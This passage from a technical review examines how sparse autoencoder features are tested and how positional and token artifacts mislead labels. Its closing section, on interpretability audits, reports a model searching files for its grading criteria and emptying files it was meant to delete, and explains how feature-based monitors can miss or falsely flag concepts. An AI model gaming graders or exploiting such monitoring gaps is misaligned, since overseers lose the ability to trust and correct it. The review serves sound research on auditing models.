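Next, they found the tokens and short phrases that most activated each candidate feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary passages. They used eight methods, such as placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding them with the words that usually precede them. They compared 500 edited passages with 500 unedited ones and classified each feature by its strongest response to any method. A $d$ of at least 0.8 counted as a large effect, 0.5 to 0.8 as medium, and 0.2 to 0.5 as small. Features below 0.2, or without a statistically significant change, counted as context-dependent.

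The table shows the results for one layer of each model, using the mathematics dataset:

| Model | Large effect | At least a small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 37% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 2% | 56% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 21 | 8% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% | 45% |

Ma and colleagues tested 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, dataset or ranking method. Their headline range of 45% to 90% covers the 14 main configurations. Including the other eight widens the range to 43% to 96%.

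Chance cannot explain these percentages. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so even the best of eight methods would rarely reach 0.2 by chance. But a feature can show a small effect even if the inserted words activate it less strongly than reasoning does. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning, so the averages nearly match because of a minority of very high activations.

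It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the particular words. In the same configuration, placing the tokens at the start was the most effective method for 69.7% of features, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the tokens' presence is usually enough. However, this method also puts the tokens near the attention sink and moves all the other text to later positions, while the comparison passages had nothing inserted. Inserting three arbitrary words in the same place would show how much of the change comes from the insertion alone.

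That control matters because added text can affect many features. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, edited 1,000 prompts in six ways and measured the features at the same target words each time. Some edits added irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper, while others made only local changes to punctuation or individual words. They looked at the features that changed most consistently. In all 27 SAEs tested, from eight language models, these features changed more after the additions than after the local changes.

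A feature that responds to inserted words can still be a real part of the model's computation. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to a single vocabulary item. This significantly lowered the model's score for the corresponding token in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, counting each combination of model and dictionary separately. The typical effect was small, though. For features tied to content nouns, only 13% of deletions changed the score by more than 0.1. A feature for "wait" may therefore contribute to the model's output even if "reasoning" is the wrong label for it.

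### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some candidates did not respond to inserted words, so Ma and colleagues tested them with longer texts. They took up to 20 such features from each configuration and gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro examples of each feature's activity. Gemini proposed a pattern that might explain the activity, then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- A false positive is a text without reasoning that raises the feature above half its highest activation on the reasoning texts.
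- A false negative is a paraphrase of a strongly activating reasoning text that keeps the meaning but leaves the feature below 5% of that highest activation.

Gemini could write up to five candidates of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds. The search stopped early once it found three valid examples of each. Gemini then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature, meaning that it activated on reasoning, stayed inactive on text that only sounded like reasoning, and remained active when the wording changed.

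None of the 248 features in the main experiments qualified, and neither did any in the additional experiments. Feature 163 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a typical example, was active on plans for answering a question, but also on directions for tourists walking to a temple, which had the same pattern of "to reach", "first need to" and "then". It was inactive on a paraphrase of one of the plans that left out these expressions. Another feature responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", whether the text was about multiplication or packing china.

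The false positives are convincing because packing china is clearly not mathematical reasoning. They show that these features are not specific to reasoning. A feature could still be useful if such errors were rare, but Gemini searched deliberately for failures, so its results do not show how often they occur on ordinary text.

Some of the false negatives are weaker evidence. One original text described the steps of working out which areas of AI were advancing fastest. Its paraphrase seems to just state that generative AI is advancing rapidly, which keeps the conclusion but drops most of the steps. A genuine reasoning feature might therefore correctly stay inactive on it. Gemini also both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgment, so an error in how it classifies reasoning could affect both. Running the same procedure on a feature with a well-established meaning would help test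 whether any feature can pass.

Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top candidates in Gemma 3 12B while it answered test questions. Accuracy on a mathematics competition stayed at 26.7% for one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% for the others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. None of the features improved the model's reasoning. However, the intervention added twice each feature's highest activation at every step. A change that large could disrupt a model regardless of what the feature represents, so these results are weak evidence about the labels.

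The conclusion applies only to the idea that a single feature represents reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, and so fail their criteria despite containing relevant information. Reasoning could also be spread over many features or represented nonlinearly, so that no single feature tracks it. The experiments cover only features selected by contrasting two datasets. For these features, there is strong evidence that a difference in activation does not justify the label "reasoning".

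### What a failed paraphrase can mean

A feature can miss a paraphrase because its label is wrong or because the dictionary represents the right concept unreliably. To measure the second problem, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 short passages that activated a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had an automated explanation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

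Human judges rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Flaws in the new passages therefore do not explain the failures.

Tian and colleagues shortened each feature's examples to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They first had to exclude features that stopped responding to their own examples after this change. Shortening an example changes both the context and the position of the token. The exclusion step would remove a feature that responds only late in a text, so their results provide little evidence about positional features.

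The TopK rule is one cause of missed paraphrases. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied its effect in GPT-2 dictionaries. A slight change in wording can push a feature just below the cutoff, even if the evidence for its concept has hardly changed. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. Increasing $k$, the number of features allowed to be active, made the problem worse for rare features. They remained active in an average of 64.5% of paraphrases at $k = 32$, but only 49.7% at $k = 128$. The extra places go to low-scoring features, many of which have nearly equal scores.

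This effect probably explains few of Ma and colleagues' false negatives, because their paraphrases started from texts that activated the features strongly. It matters more when a researcher paraphrases a randomly chosen example. Recording the feature's score before the cutoff is applied would show whether the feature fell just below the cutoff or did not respond at all.

A paraphrase also changes more than the feature it targets. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares deleting a feature's activation with rewriting the text to remove the pattern the feature tracks. For a feature labeled "labels or headers appearing at the start of paragraphs or sections", the rewrites on average lowered its activation by only 14% and changed the other active features by 8%. They also changed the detector's score nearly four times as much as deleting the feature did,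 so most of that change must have come from other parts of the text. In any such test, the target feature's activation after the edit is as important as the model's output.

### Adding newlines without adding paragraphs

Sun and colleagues identified paragraph features by their correlation with the distance from the last newline. Because newlines are only a proxy for paragraph breaks, they then added newlines that changed a text's formatting but not its paragraph structure. A feature that tracked only the distance from the last newline would restart at each added newline, but feature 8680 in layer 5 continued to track the original paragraphs.

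The result suggests that the model represents where a paragraph begins, not just where a newline occurs. Sun and colleagues describe this as a general property of paragraph-tracking features, but their example shows one feature on one text. A more superficial cue could also explain the result, because many tokenizers have a separate token for two newlines in a row, which often marks a paragraph break. If the added newlines were single, a feature for the double-newline token would also have been unaffected by them.

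Deleting the break between two real paragraphs would also show whether the feature can detect a new paragraph from its content alone. Adding a double newline in the middle of a paragraph would show whether that token is enough to restart the feature.

### Image features away from their cause

In a vision transformer, attention can carry information from one patch to any other, so a feature may be active on different patches from the ones that caused it to activate. In their DINOv2 dictionary, Fel and colleagues found that for several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important features for recognizing the class was active almost everywhere except on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" features.

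On a heat map, such a feature looks like a detector for grass or some other background. Fel and colleagues masked different parts of the image and measured the effect on the feature. When they masked the animal, the feature disappeared from the background patches, even though those patches were unchanged. A real background feature would have remained. They interpret the feature as representing something like "the object is in this image, but not at this patch".

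This is good evidence against the background label for the images shown, though Fel and colleagues present it as a qualitative pattern, without a count. Masking also does not show whether the feature depends on the animal itself or on any prominent object in that part of the picture. Moving the animal to a corner, or replacing it with a chair of similar size, would help distinguish these possibilities.

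In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found similar cases in CLIP using attribution, which works backward through the network to estimate how much each input patch contributed to a feature's activation. A feature they labeled "despair" was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but attribution traced the activity to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They report that the feature is active only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face.

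Attribution is an estimate, so it was checked by editing images. The test started with a blank image and inserted the original patches one at a time, in order of either attribution or the feature's activation. The feature recovered much faster with the attribution order in the layers tested. Even for features that seemed active in the right place, attribution was slightly better at finding the patches that mattered.

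Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in the dictionary for each layer. Before layer 9, the few features whose location did not match their cause were all active only on the class token. The proportion of mismatched features peaked at about 14% in layer 22. This is a rough estimate because the judgments were subjective and covered only 100 features per layer. The sample may also be unrepresentative because it came from Matryoshka dictionaries, whose earliest features have to reconstruct the activation without help from the later ones and so tend to be more general.

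### A feature active in the first 20 tokens

Several edits can work together to test what a feature responds to. Suppose a feature is active on most of the first 20 tokens of documents and hardly anywhere else. It might track distance from the start, or it might respond to the wording of titles, since most of the documents open with one.

It might also reflect leakage from the first token, which is an attention sink. In an attention head that gives all tokens equal weight, the first token's share of the output falls to 10% by the tenth position and 5% by the twentieth. A feature that responds to the first token's value vector, and is active only when that token's share is at least 5%, would switch off after exactly 20 tokens.

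Existing data may already rule out titles as the cause. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes how developers often join documents and cut the result into sequences of fixed length. Many sequences therefore begin in the middle of a document. If the feature is just as active at the start of these sequences, titles cannot explain it.

Otherwise, the researcher can edit the documents. In the table, every text begins with a special start token, and any prepended text goes between this token and the title:

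| Edit | If it tracks distance from the start | If it tracks title wording | If it reflects leakage from the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepend 40 tokens of ordinary text | Active on the first 20 new tokens, inactive on the title | Active on the title, inactive on the new text | Active on the first 20 new tokens, inactive on the title |
| Move the title to the middle of the document | Active on whatever text now comes first | Active on the title in its new place | Active on whatever text now comes first |
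| Remove the start token | Little change | Little change | Inactive if the sink disappears, little change if the next token becomes the sink |

The first two edits distinguish title wording from the other explanations, but they cannot distinguish distance from leakage, because the text that comes first is also closest to the sink. Only the third edit can, and its result depends on how the model was trained.

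*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* compares small models with about 120 million parameters. In a model that always had a start token during training, removing the token lowered the measured strength of the sink from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to 1,900). After that much damage, the feature could stop activating under any of the three explanations. A model trained without a fixed start token used whatever token came first as its sink, at a strength of about 65%. Removing the first token from such a model would leave a sink in place, so the result would be uninformative.

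The sink may also move when the text changes. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that when models were trained with a fixed token at a chosen position, that token became the sink if it was near the start, but the first token became the sink if the fixed token was placed beyond about the sixteenth position. Measuring attention after each edit would show where the sink is.

GPT-2 allows a cleaner test because it adds a position vector to each token. A researcher could keep the text and the first token's position vector the same but give every later token the vector from 40 positions further on. The feature should stop activating if it depends on those vectors, but should change little if it reflects leakage, provided that attention to the first token stays the same. The test does not apply directly to models with rotary embeddings, because changing their position numbers also changes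 attention to the first token.

Leakage may be how a model without position vectors measures distance, so the two explanations may be compatible. If so, removing the sink would stop a feature from activating even though it tracks position. The edit would show where the signal comes from, but not that the label is wrong.

A feature may also depend on both wording and position. Suppose that title words add 6 to its score, an early position adds 5, and a constant subtracts 4, with negative totals set to zero:

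| | First 20 tokens | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Title words | 7 | 2 |
| Other words | 1 | 0 |

Moving the title reduces the activation from 7 to 2, which on its own suggests a positional feature. Replacing the title with other words reduces the activation from 7 to 1, which suggests a title feature. Only the full set of four cases shows that the feature depends on both the title and its position.

Real features can be mixed in this way. Dorrell describes a GPT-2 feature (number 16021 in a dictionary for layer 8) that is active on 6% to 38% of tokens at each of the first 40 positions and almost never later. An early position seems to be necessary but not sufficient, since the feature is inactive on most early tokens.

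### Edits outside the dictionary's training range

A dictionary's features are reliable only for activations like those it was trained on, and editing an input can produce very different activations. Prepending text can move a passage past the longest position in the training data. The positional features in Chughtai and Lau's GPT-2 dictionary became active again at such positions. Removing a start token can change every activation in the sequence, and an image with only a few patches filled in looks unlike any photograph.

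Dorrell shows how misleading a dictionary can become in such conditions. When he applied the layer-8 dictionary to layer 6 of the same model, the unexplained variance rose from 14% to 47%. Feature 16021 was now active on all of the first 40 tokens, so it looked purely positional. At layer 10, the reconstruction was worse than using the average activation. Another feature, active on 1% to 3% of tokens at layer 8, was active on 84% to 99% at every position. The texts were identical, so the difference came entirely from using the dictionary on unfamiliar activations.

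Researchers should check reconstruction error after editing a text, just as they would after switching layers, although most edits are a less drastic change. If the error rises sharply, a change in a feature's activity is weak evidence about its label. In models with massive activations, researchers should measure this error outside PC1. Using shorter insertions and several different texts of the same length makes it easier to tell a response to position from a response to an unusual input.

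## Dictionaries designed to separate content from position and token identity

Changing how a dictionary learns can test an explanation of why it has so few content features. If an SAE uses features for token identity because nothing else in the dictionary represents it, adding a component that does should free those features for content. Four recent designs are based on explanations like this, and all four show signs of more content features. But none of their main evaluations measured how many features are positional, and some of the new objectives could favor positional features.

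### A lookup table for token identity

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) note in *Tokenized SAEs* that some short sequences of tokens occur millions of times more often than others in the training text. Even in later layers, an activation closely resembles the one that its token produces on its own. A dictionary can therefore easily reduce its average error by learning the common tokens. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public GPT-2 dictionary reconstruct common single tokens.

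Their remedy adds one learned vector per vocabulary item to the decoder's output:

$$\hat{x}_t = b_d + w_{\text{token}(t)} + \sum_i f_i(x_t)\, d_i .$$

The vector $w$ starts as the activation that the token produces when only the beginning-of-sequence marker precedes it. The encoder stays the same, so a feature can still respond to a particular token, but doing so brings less benefit.

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized dictionaries matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary dictionaries with about 25% fewer active features. In layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, inserting a tokenized dictionary's reconstruction raised the model's prediction error by 4.5%, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary dictionary. Some of this gain may come from size, because the table adds 50,257 vectors to a GPT-2 dictionary of 12,288 features, making it about five times as large.

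The features themselves are a better test of the diagnosis, and the evidence from them is encouraging but limited. Fewer than 5% of the features in the tokenized dictionaries were strongly active on any token shown alone. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features from each dictionary on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics), without knowing which dictionary each feature came from. The average for TopK rose from 1.7 to 3.0.

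Many of the new features seem to track short phrases, though. Of the first 25 features in one tokenized dictionary, only one followed an overall theme, movie storylines. Others responded to parts of words, a number followed by "feet" or "degrees", or words near punctuation. This fits the diagnosis, since short combinations of tokens are the next most common patterns once the table represents single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending the table to longer sequences.

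### Agreement between neighboring tokens

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute the shortage of content features to training that treats every token separately. The subject of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next, while grammatical roles change with almost every word. They therefore designate 20% of the features as high-level. These have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the other 80% add the remaining detail. An extra loss encourages the high-level activations $z$ of neighboring tokens to agree:

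$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)} .$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, and $i$ and $j$ index the $N$ pairs of neighboring tokens in a training batch. The loss falls when a token's activations resemble those of the token before it, and rises when they resemble those of tokens from other pairs. Without the second part, high-level features that never changed would minimize the loss. The full loss also includes a symmetric version of this term.

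The main test used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Classifiers trained on temporal SAE features were better at identifying a question's subject, and which question a token came from, than classifiers trained on features from two other kinds of dictionary. They were about as good at identifying parts of speech. Smoothness alone was not enough to match these results, since replacing the contrastive loss in Pythia-160M with a plain penalty on differences between neighboring tokens lowered accuracy by 7 points for the subject and 10 points for the question.

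The temporal SAE did not improve automated explanation scores. All three kinds of dictionary scored 0.83 in Gemma 2 2B, and the temporal SAE scored slightly lower in Pythia-160M. This is only weak evidence against the design, because a feature that tracks a single token can score as well as one that tracks a concept.

Position could account for part of the classification results. The test used the last 20 tokens of each question, and questions differ in length. These tokens occupy positions 41 to 60 in a 60-token question and 181 to 200 in a 200-token question, so a positional feature would help distinguish the two questions. It could also help identify a question's subject if some subjects tend to have longer questions.

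The same ambiguity affects a study of Anthropic's data on human preferences. Features labeled "transition words and phrases" and "legal and formal language" were more active on the responses that people had rejected, which averaged 49 tokens against 38 for the preferred ones. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues conclude that the features revealed a spurious link with length in the data, because long responses contain more quotations and formal language. But they averaged each feature's activation over the response, so a feature that became more active later in a text would produce the same pattern. Cutting both responses to the same length would separate the two explanations.

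In one experiment, the input consisted of a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, joined together. The eight most active features in Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues' dictionary tended to switch on or off at the boundaries between texts. Position changes by only one token there, so this is some evidence against a positional explanation. Some features stayed active in later, unrelated texts, possibly because the model itself retains earlier context.

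### Whole passages instead of tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, go further and train the dictionary on a model's activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average it receives. Another, Cross-Chunk, predicts the average of the neighboring chunk in the same document, which the model processes separately. A shared subject helps with this prediction, but wording that occurs in only one of the chunks helps little. A third version combines both tasks.

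Each dictionary had 65,536 features and was trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B. An AI judge assessed 1,000 random features from each, using ten strongly activating passages per feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no simple rule about wording could explain the pattern. The judge rated 34.8% of the sampled Mean-Chunk features as high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK.

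A temporal SAE they trained for comparison reached only 16.8%, no better than BatchTopK on this measure. However, the temporal loss applies to only a fifth of the features, and a random sample from the whole dictionary would dilute any improvement in those features.

Wang and colleagues also examined the problem that Ma and colleagues had found with reasoning features. They chose one feature per dictionary for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking, which means revising a plan after an obstacle. They set each feature's detection threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded it. An AI model then rewrote 100 passages of each kind, keeping the reasoning but removing cue words such as "wait". The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the rewritten backtracking passages, while the features from BatchTopK and the temporal SAE each detected under 5%. The temporal SAE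 had the highest detection rate on the original passages, so its features seem to have depended heavily on the removed words.

The comparison is biased against the two token-level dictionaries. The rewriting removed the words that had most activated their features, but did not similarly target words that mattered to Mean-Chunk, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But 66% is far above the 5% false-alarm rate, so the Mean-Chunk feature responds to something beyond the usual cues. The result also narrows Ma and colleagues' negative finding. At least in this model, the activations contain a signal for backtracking that a token-level dictionary may fail to isolate in one feature.

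The order of averaging and encoding may explain why. Suppose a signal has a strength of 0.1 on every token, and token-specific variation has a typical size of 1. A token-level dictionary with a threshold of 0.2 discards the signal on every token. Averaging 128 activations before encoding leaves the signal at 0.1 but shrinks the variation to about the same size ($1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$), if the variation is independent between tokens. Averaging after encoding cannot recover a signal the encoder has discarded. When Wang and colleagues averaged the BatchTopK activations over 128-token chunks, the feature detected 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages.

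Cross-Chunk was better at finding related passages. Given one passage, it ranked another from the same document among the top five of 749 candidates in 77.0% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE, although the two passages had few words in common. However, chunk-level dictionaries can show that a passage contains backtracking but not which token activated the feature, and they may miss concepts that appear on only one token.

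### Neighboring image patches

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, make a similar argument about images. An ordinary SAE has the same loss if the patches of an image change places, so it has no reason to prefer one feature that covers a whole object to several that cover scattered pieces. Their spatial SAE divides the dictionary into two parts. The encoder estimates the smooth features of a patch from its 12 nearest neighbors, without using the patch itself. The other features then represent what is left. The loss contains the term

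$$\mu \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $s_i$ holds the smooth activations of patch $i$ and the sum covers all pairs of neighbors. A companion term encourages the other features to differ between neighbors.

They tested the design on DINOv2-B with registers, using photographs with a label for every object and region. For each label, they found the feature whose active patches fit it best. The match score is that feature's F1, a combined measure of missed and wrongly included patches, as a percentage of the F1 of a classifier trained on the labels. The table shows the results for TopK:

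| Active features per patch | Variance explained, ordinary | Variance explained, spatial | Match score, ordinary | Match score, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 45.1% | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| 64 | 83.3% | 61.1% | 52.6 | 61.0 |
| 256 | 91.2% | 69.1% | 48.0 | 57.3 |

With the same number of active features, the spatial SAE's match score is 8 to 9 points higher than an ordinary dictionary's, but it explains much less of the variance. The gap is smaller when both explain the same amount. At 61.1%, an ordinary dictionary with 8 active features scores 58.0 and a spatial one with 64 scores 61.0, and at about 70% the scores are equal.

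Mencattini and colleagues argue that reconstruction is the wrong standard, because the dictionary that reconstructs best may combine several concepts in one feature. This is reasonable for someone who wants a detector for each object, but less so for someone who wants an inventory of the model's representations, since almost half of the variance would be missing from it.

More smoothing can make features more coherent across a region but much worse at matching the labeled concepts. In a simpler version of the spatial SAE, increasing $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.1 made activations within labeled regions more alike, relative to those in different regions, by a median of 16 points on the paper's scale. The match score fell by 43 points.

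### Penalizing frequent features

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind targeted dense features directly. An L0 penalty depends only on the average number of active features. One feature that is active on half of all tokens therefore costs as much as five that are each active on a tenth. Their penalty adds a term for the square of each feature's firing rate $r_i$, which can be written as

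$$\lambda \sum_i r_i\left(1 + \frac{r_i}{r_0}\right).$$

The constant $r_0$ is the rate at which the two terms are equal. If $r_0$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 1, the penalty for the dense feature is now 0.5 × 6 = 3, while the total penalty for the five sparser ones is 5 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.

In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the penalty largely eliminated dense features but slightly worsened reconstruction. To judge interpretability, Smith and colleagues weighted each feature's explanation score by its firing rate, because a plain average can hide a small group of dense features. In an extreme case, a few thousand uninterpretable features could do all the reconstruction while a much larger number of features for word pairs kept the average high. The penalty had a neutral to positive effect on the weighted scores.

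A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the report that describes the penalty, objected that dense features might be the basis of a dense subspace that the model uses. Splitting them into sparser ones could then raise the explanation scores while moving the dictionary further from the model's own features. Those who replied conceded that this was plausible and described the penalty as a proof of concept. The retraining experiments by Sun and colleagues strengthen the objection, because they trace dense features to signals in the activations.

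For example, with $r_0$ at 10%, the penalty for Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 feature for late positions, which is active on about 40% of tokens, would be 0.4 × 5 = 2. Four features that each covered a quarter of the same range would have a total penalty of only 0.8. If reconstruction were equally good, the penalty would favor replacing the one feature with these four, none of which would be dense by the usual definition, so the dictionary would have fewer dense features but more positional ones. The penalty would barely affect a feature active only on the first token, because its firing rate is already low.

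### A separate dense part

A compromise would be to give dense signals their own part of the dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + U U^\top (x - b_d) + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The columns of $U$ are a small number of perpendicular unit vectors, and this part can be active on every token without a sparsity penalty. Training without PC1 is the special case in which $U$ has a single column, fixed in advance. In the final layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 105 dense features would need at most 105 of the 2,304 available directions, and fewer if many of the features form opposite pairs.

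A researcher would have to limit the size of the dense part, because with 2,304 directions it would leave nothing for the sparse features to represent. Training on squared error would fill it with the directions of greatest variance, whether they carried position or content, so the researcher could not assume that it held only artifacts. The context-binding features in Gemma's middle layers, for example, are dense but track the subject of a text, and an inventory that ignored the dense part could miss them.

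A more targeted version would use a table like Dooms and Wilhelm's, but with a vector for each position instead of each token. In GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 mostly reflects position, this table should capture most of that signal. It could not capture the distance from the last sentence or paragraph break, because that distance varies between texts at the same position.

Researchers can also keep an ordinary dictionary and group its features afterward. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues grouped features by how strongly they tended to activate together or exclude one another. In synthetic data, the groups matched the curves that generated the activations. In a real dictionary, features for successive ranges of positions might form such a group. A person would still have to recognize the group as positional, but could then count it as one variable.

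### Position also changes smoothly

A preference for features that change slowly cannot by itself separate subject matter from position, because position also changes slowly. For example, if the pairs in a batch for the temporal loss come from random positions in 128-token texts, a feature active at positions 40 to 60 has nearly the same activation on most neighboring tokens and is inactive on 84% of the other pairs. It therefore helps distinguish a token's true neighbor from the rest, just as a topic feature does. Drawing the other pairs from the same position in different texts would remove this advantage.

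The spatial penalty can favor position more strongly than content. On DINOv2's 16 × 16 grid, a feature that is equally active on the four leftmost columns covers 64 patches, as does one that is equally active on an 8 × 8 object in the middle of the image. The column feature differs between 78 pairs of neighboring patches and the object feature between 156, so the object feature's penalty is twice as large. The column feature has fewer differing pairs because three of its sides lie on the edge of the grid, where there are no neighbors beyond it.

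Some of the similarity that the spatial SAE exploits is probably positional. Mencattini and colleagues averaged DINOv2's activations over many images at each patch position, which should remove most of the content of individual images, and the averages still resembled the image grid. Their encoder also substitutes a learned vector for any neighbor outside the image, which directly signals that a patch is near the edge. Subtracting the average activation at each position before training would remove much of the positional signal, along with any content that usually appears in the same place, such as sky. Their synthetic tests place concepts at random, so they cannot show whether the SAE exploits positional similarity. The dictionary also leaves out the class and register tokens, so it has no features for anything that appears only in them.

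Tokenized SAEs do not favor smoothness, but only their sparse features can represent position, because a token's lookup vector is the same at every position. One of the three features that Dooms and Wilhelm illustrate in detail marks the ends of sentences.

Chunk-level dictionaries are less exposed. If an activation is roughly the sum of a content part $c_t$ and a position part $p_t$, the average over a chunk of $L$ tokens is

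$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} c_t + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} p_t .$$

Wang and colleagues restart the position count for every chunk, so the second term depends only on the chunk's length. A Mean-Chunk dictionary could still learn features for length, especially in a model with massive activations. A value of 3,000 on the first token adds about 94 to the average of a 32-token chunk but only about 6 to that of a 512-token chunk. Using chunks of a single length would make the second term constant.

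Even chunk length is of little use in Cross-Chunk training. The training pairs cover all 25 combinations of five chunk lengths, so the length of one chunk should carry little information about the average of the next. Cross-Chunk is the only one of these designs whose training target makes position nearly useless. A direct test would compare how much of each feature's variance chunk length explains in Cross-Chunk and Mean-Chunk dictionaries.

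## How artifacts can mislead an audit of what a model represents

An audit examines a trained model for unwanted behavior, such as deceiving users or cheating on tasks. Outputs alone may not reveal what the model represents internally, so some auditors also use sparse dictionaries. They choose features that seem relevant, label each one from the texts that activate it most, and trace or steer the features to see how they influence the output. From this they draw a conclusion about the model, for example that it represented its action as breaking a rule. Artifacts can introduce errors at each step.

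### Features in developers' audits

Anthropic describes its audits in system cards, the test reports it publishes for new models. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training. In February 2026, Anthropic listed sparse autoencoder features among the methods it had "experimented with" in assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, it used these features on a larger scale to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

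The Mythos Preview dictionary covered one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic started from a list of concepts that included deception, unsafe behavior and distress. To find the corresponding features, it used an automated pipeline to build contrastive pairs, which are matched examples with and without a concept. It also added features that researchers had noticed in individual transcripts.

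Next, Anthropic recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript sampled during training. It flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and Anthropic discarded the clusters where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most concerning clusters that remained.

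In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a file system for its task's grading criteria. The search is visible in the transcript, so the label matters little after a reviewer has used it to find the transcript. The label matters more in another case, where the model had to delete some files but a bug left it without the tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this. Anthropic inferred that the model represented its action as morally wrong. The commands alone do not show that, so the inference depends on the label.

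The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, says interpretability analyses indicate that the model knows when its actions are transgressive, but does not name the methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, analyzed the model's internals using natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation directly into a written description. This removes the need to label individual features, though a written description can also be wrong.

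### Choosing features by contrast

Contrastive pairs protect against signals that are the same in every text. For example, a feature for the massive activation on the first token has nearly the same value with and without the concept, so it does not stand out. But the pairs can differ in more than the concept, including in token position. To find a direction for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared prompts containing a statement such as "this is a test" with prompts that described the same situation without it. A ten-token statement would move every later token by ten positions, and a positional signal can respond to that shift.

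Anthropic found that this direction was noisy and only weakly correlated with another measure of evaluation awareness. Position may not have caused this, but adding neutral text of the same length to the shorter prompts would show whether it did. The added text would not remove cue words, which activated many of the reasoning features that Ma and colleagues had chosen with a contrastive method.

Flagging transcripts by their highest activation makes long transcripts more likely to be flagged by chance. If a feature exceeds its threshold by chance on one token in 100,000, a transcript of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false flag, and one of 50,000 tokens has a 39% chance. If the calibration transcripts are shorter than the ones under review, long sessions will look suspicious for this reason alone. Reviewers can discard the false alarms later, but this takes time.

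Looking only at a feature's highest activation in a transcript can also hide a concept. If a deception feature always activates at 15 on the first token and at 8 on deceptive statements, its maximum is 15 in both honest and deceptive transcripts.

### How a rare artifact can fill a shortlist

Auditors also choose features by their importance to the output, and this can select many artifacts even when artifacts are rare in the dictionary as a whole. In one set of GPT-2 dictionaries with 3,072 features each, Delisle and Tan counted an average of 65 tiles, or 2.1% of the features. A random sample of 50 features would contain about one tile, but the 50 most important features contained about 47.

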